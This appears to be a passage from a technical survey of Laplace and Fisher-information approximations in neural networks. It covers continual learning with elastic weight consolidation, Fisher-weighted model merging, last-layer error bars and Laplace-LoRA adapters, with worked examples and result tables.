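To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise shaped by the inverse Fisher diagonal did less harm than equal noise on every weight. Noise confined to directions with zero Fisher information should have done no harm, but it did as much as the inverse-Fisher noise. They conclude that their method "under-estimates parameter uncertainty", but it seems to overestimate posterior variance. If moving the weights in these directions harms the agent, their true variance is probably smaller than the Fisher information implies. The test is indirect because it measures the game score instead of the loss.

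### Should each old task have its own penalty?

With three or more tasks, EWC can add a separate penalty around the solution to each earlier task. Huszár (2017) objects in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that this counts the first task's data twice. Training on task B already included a penalty around θ_A, so the solution θ_B reflects both tasks.

Suppose three tasks each determine a weight with precision 1, and the best values of the weight for the three tasks are 0, 3 and 6. Training on all of them together gives 3. EWC gives 0 after the first task and 1.5 after the second.

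| Penalty while learning the third task | Result | Shares of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One penalty at 1.5 with precision 2 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Penalties at 0 and 1.5 with precision 1 each | 2.5 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 |

Separate penalties give the first task three times as much influence as the second. Huszár recommends a single penalty around the latest solution, with a precision that sums the contributions of all earlier tasks. The storage for this penalty also doesn't grow with the number of tasks. He notes that tuning a separate multiplier for each task could hide the bias toward the first task in experiments.

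Kirkpatrick and colleagues responded in 2018 with a note, *The Elastic Weight Consolidation Penalty is Empirically Valid*. Their original paper had pointed out that two quadratic penalties can be combined into one, but in the example the combined penalty is centred at 0.75, not 1.5.

*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) still defines EWC with a separate penalty for each old task, while van de Ven uses a single penalty. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* derives the single-penalty version as a limiting case of tempered variational inference.

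### What do correlations add?

*Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) compared single and separate penalties, using both diagonal and KFAC curvature, by training a small network on 50 permuted-MNIST tasks in sequence. The single penalty kept accuracy higher than separate ones, especially with diagonal curvature, which supports Huszár. But the choice of curvature mattered more. With KFAC and a single penalty, average accuracy after 50 tasks was above 90%, close to that of a network trained on all the tasks together.

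Their multiplier has a natural value of 1, and a very different best value would indicate a poor approximation. The best value for KFAC was 3. Ritter and colleagues conclude that the Laplace approximation overestimates the uncertainty of the weights, particularly in its diagonal form. They didn't test multipliers below 1, so their search could not have shown that the approximation underestimates the uncertainty. Still, accuracy on the first task was already declining at 1, and a weaker penalty would probably have made the decline worse.

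No multiplier gave the diagonal version a good balance between old and new tasks. The two correlated weights from the pruning example may illustrate why. Raising both weights by 0.1 increases the energy by 1.95, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount increases it by only 0.05. The diagonal penalty is 1 in both cases, so it is too weak in the steep direction and too strong in the flat one. A larger multiplier reduces the first error but worsens the second.

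They also trained a convolutional network on five image datasets in sequence, in the order shown from left to right in the table. The figures are final test accuracies, in per cent, with separate penalties for each task.

| Curvature | MNIST | notMNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 97.83 | 94.73 | 89.13 | 79.80 | 53.29 | 82.96 |
| KFAC | 97.85 | 94.92 | 89.31 | 85.75 | 58.78 | 85.32 |

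The two versions retain performance on the first three datasets about equally well, but the diagonal version does worse on the last two. The differences between single and separate penalties are small here, so Huszár's correction matters less in some settings than in others.

Daxberger and colleagues improved the single-penalty approach by tuning the prior precision during training. They reached around 96% accuracy after ten permuted-MNIST tasks, and the KFAC version did better than the mean-field method VOGN. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 50-task figure above, because ten tasks are much easier to retain.

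Even a penalty that includes all correlations between weights relies on the old task's loss staying quadratic as the weights change. *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, a systematic review, cites a comparison in which such penalties failed as tasks became less similar. Dissimilar tasks can require larger weight changes, which may take the weights out of the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate.

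### Merging models

Merging combines several fine-tuned copies of a network without further training. In *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (2022), Matena and Raffel treat each copy as the centre of a diagonal Gaussian and choose the weights with the highest combined density:

θ_i = Σ_m P_mi θ_mi / Σ_m P_mi,

where θ_mi is weight i in model m and P_mi is its precision. This is the same average as in EWC, but it combines networks that have already finished training. If two copies have values of 1 and 3 with precisions of 100 and 300, the merged weight is 2.5.

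The formula depends only on the ratio between the models' precisions for the same weight, so an error that multiplies a weight's precision by the same number in every model cancels, even if that number differs from weight to weight. When the models' data sets differ in size, a Fisher entry averaged over examples must be multiplied by N, the number of examples in that model's data set.

Fisher-weighted merging also requires the models to use their weights in compatible ways. For the network with output w₁w₂x, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but Fisher weighting merges them into about (1.09, 0.11), which reduces the slope from 1 to 0.12. Copies fine-tuned from one pre-trained network are less likely to have this problem because they start from the same weights.

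Correlations also matter when merging models. RegMean, from Jin and colleagues' *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022), replaces the diagonal with a matrix of products between each layer's inputs, much like the one in GPTQ. They reported significantly better results than with Fisher weighting. Merging can work well without accurate posterior variances, since Li and colleagues replaced the empirical Fisher with Adam's running average of squared gradients and got nearly as good results overall.

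### Error bars from the last layer

Multiplying all the variances by ten leaves the ranking of weights unchanged, but it can change a predicted probability considerably. For two classes, if the log-odds have mean μ and variance s under the posterior, the average probability is approximately

1 / (1 + exp(−μ / √(1 + πs/8))).

With μ = 4, the probability is 92% for a variance of 4, 73% for a variance of 40, and 98% for a variance of 0.4. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) extends this approximation to many classes by replacing the softmax function, for which the corresponding average has no exact formula.

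Applying the Laplace approximation only to the last layer is usually the safest way to get such variances. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, state that the most practical Laplace methods take this approach. With the earlier layers fixed, the outputs are linear in the remaining weights, so the residual term R is zero and the GGN is the exact Hessian. The usual losses are also convex in these weights, so with a Gaussian prior there is a single minimum, which further training of that layer can find with little computation. The fixed features also rule out swapping or rescaling hidden units.

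The last layer is often small enough to make the diagonal approximation unnecessary. A ResNet-18 with ten classes has 5,130 weights in its last layer, including biases. Their full precision matrix has 26 million entries and takes up about 105 megabytes.

A classifier's posterior still isn't exactly Gaussian, and if the features separate the classes perfectly, it resembles the posterior for the coin that landed heads ten times out of ten. The covariance is also conditional on all the weights in the earlier layers, so it leaves out uncertainty about the features.

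Daxberger and colleagues compared how well last-layer Laplace and other methods detect unfamiliar images. They reported the same kind of detection percentage as in the earlier comparison with the prior alone.

| Method | Trained on MNIST | Trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of separately trained networks | 97.5 | 94.0 |
| Last-layer Laplace, KFAC | 96.2 | 92.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace, full empirical Fisher | 96.4 | 92.4 |
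| SWAG | 96.5 | 91.3 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 96.1 | 90.6 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 95.8 | 88.7 |

The ensemble was best, but last-layer Laplace took hardly more time than using the trained network alone. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise call ensembles the gold standard, and say that methods that explore several peaks of the posterior give the strongest uncertainty estimates. Daxberger and colleagues tested last-layer Laplace on five data sets with realistic changes between training and test data, and found it much better calibrated than the trained network and competitive with ensembles and temperature scaling.

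These results are weak evidence about the variances, because temperature scaling uses no variances and Zhdanov and colleagues did about as well without curvature. Last-layer Laplace doesn't always help. In David's tests on CIFAR-100, it had a worse negative log-likelihood than both the trained network alone and temperature scaling.

### Should the variances shrink as the data grow?

*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) tested regression error bars from an approximation that covers all the layers but keeps only the directions of highest curvature. The network had a million weights and was trained on about 930 measurements of concrete strength. With 50 directions and the standard precision, intervals meant to cover 90% of held-out measurements covered only about 60%. Replacing the summed loss with the mean loss removes N from the precision,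 and the intervals then reached the 90% target with three directions.

Removing N is equivalent to tempering the likelihood with a temperature of N. It makes the variances along steep directions up to about 930 times as large and stops them from shrinking as the dataset grows. The approximation also discards the flattest directions, where the posterior is widest, so the standard precision is likely to lose some coverage.

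The intervals also seem to leave out measurement noise. In a second test with known noise, intervals from the tangent model covered about 75% of the data with 100 training examples and 40% with 1,000, against a target of 95%. If the intervals had included the noise, an accurate average prediction would have been enough to cover about 95%, however small the weight variances were. Uncertainty about the underlying function should shrink with more data even though the noise in a new measurement should not, so the low coverage is weak evidence against the Bayesian factor of N.

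### Adapters for language models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a language model by freezing a weight matrix W₀ and learning a correction BA, the product of two much smaller matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, this reduces the trainable weights from 16.8 million to 65,536. A Laplace approximation over the adapters therefore takes much less compute than one over the whole model.

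But adapters don't share the last layer's main advantage. The correction is the product BA, so replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves it unchanged for any invertible 8 × 8 matrix M. If B and A have full rank, this gives each adapter 64 flat directions, just as the network with output w₁w₂x has one. The language model's later layers also make its output non-linear in the adapter weights.

Yang and colleagues' Laplace-LoRA (2023) deals with these problems by using KFAC-style curvature and predicting with the tangent model. They found that it considerably improved the calibration of fine-tuned language models. Since the method keeps correlations within each layer, its success isn't evidence for the diagonal approximation.

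Adapters do make it easier to calculate the curvature on the right data, because whoever trains an adapter has the fine-tuning data, while the original training text of a language model is usually unavailable. To test the effect of using the wrong data, Grünefeld and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort messages into 20 newsgroups. They calculated curvature from one group of topics at a time and compared the resulting uncertainties with those from all the topics. Each version's relative uncertainty was lowest on the topics used to calculate its curvature.

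Giving every weight the same variance preserved the ranking of test messages better than any of these single-group versions, with a rank correlation with the reference of 0.979, compared with 0.920 to 0.962. This doesn't show that equal variances are correct, because the reference was itself a Laplace approximation. On small regression problems with non-linear networks, where posterior samples were available for comparison, the Laplace version had a rank correlation of 0.97 and equal variances had 0.81. Correlation ignores overall scale, so neither comparison tests the absolute variances that error bars need.

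### Assumptions and evidence by use

| Use | Main assumptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning with the diagonal | Loss quadratic between the weight and zero; weak correlations | Wanda is competitive on language models, but Optimal Brain Surgeon shows how correlations can reverse the ranking |
| Quantisation with independent rounding | Loss quadratic over one rounding step; zero slope on average | The diagonal gives the exact average rise for a quadratic loss; GPTQ uses correlations to reduce it |
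| Elastic weight consolidation | Useful relative precisions; tuned multiplier; old loss quadratic near the new solution | Beats equal penalties in tests by Kirkpatrick and colleagues; loses to KFAC in tests by Ritter and colleagues |
| Fisher-weighted merging | Correct precision ratios between models; compatible weights; weak correlations | RegMean does better by including correlations between inputs |
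| Last-layer error bars | Fixed features; nearly Gaussian posterior; correct absolute scale | Competitive in tests by Daxberger and colleagues, but worse than temperature scaling in David's |
| Adapter error bars | Tangent model accurate; curvature from the fine-tuning data; correct absolute scale | Laplace-LoRA improves calibration, but with KFAC-style curvature instead of the diagonal |
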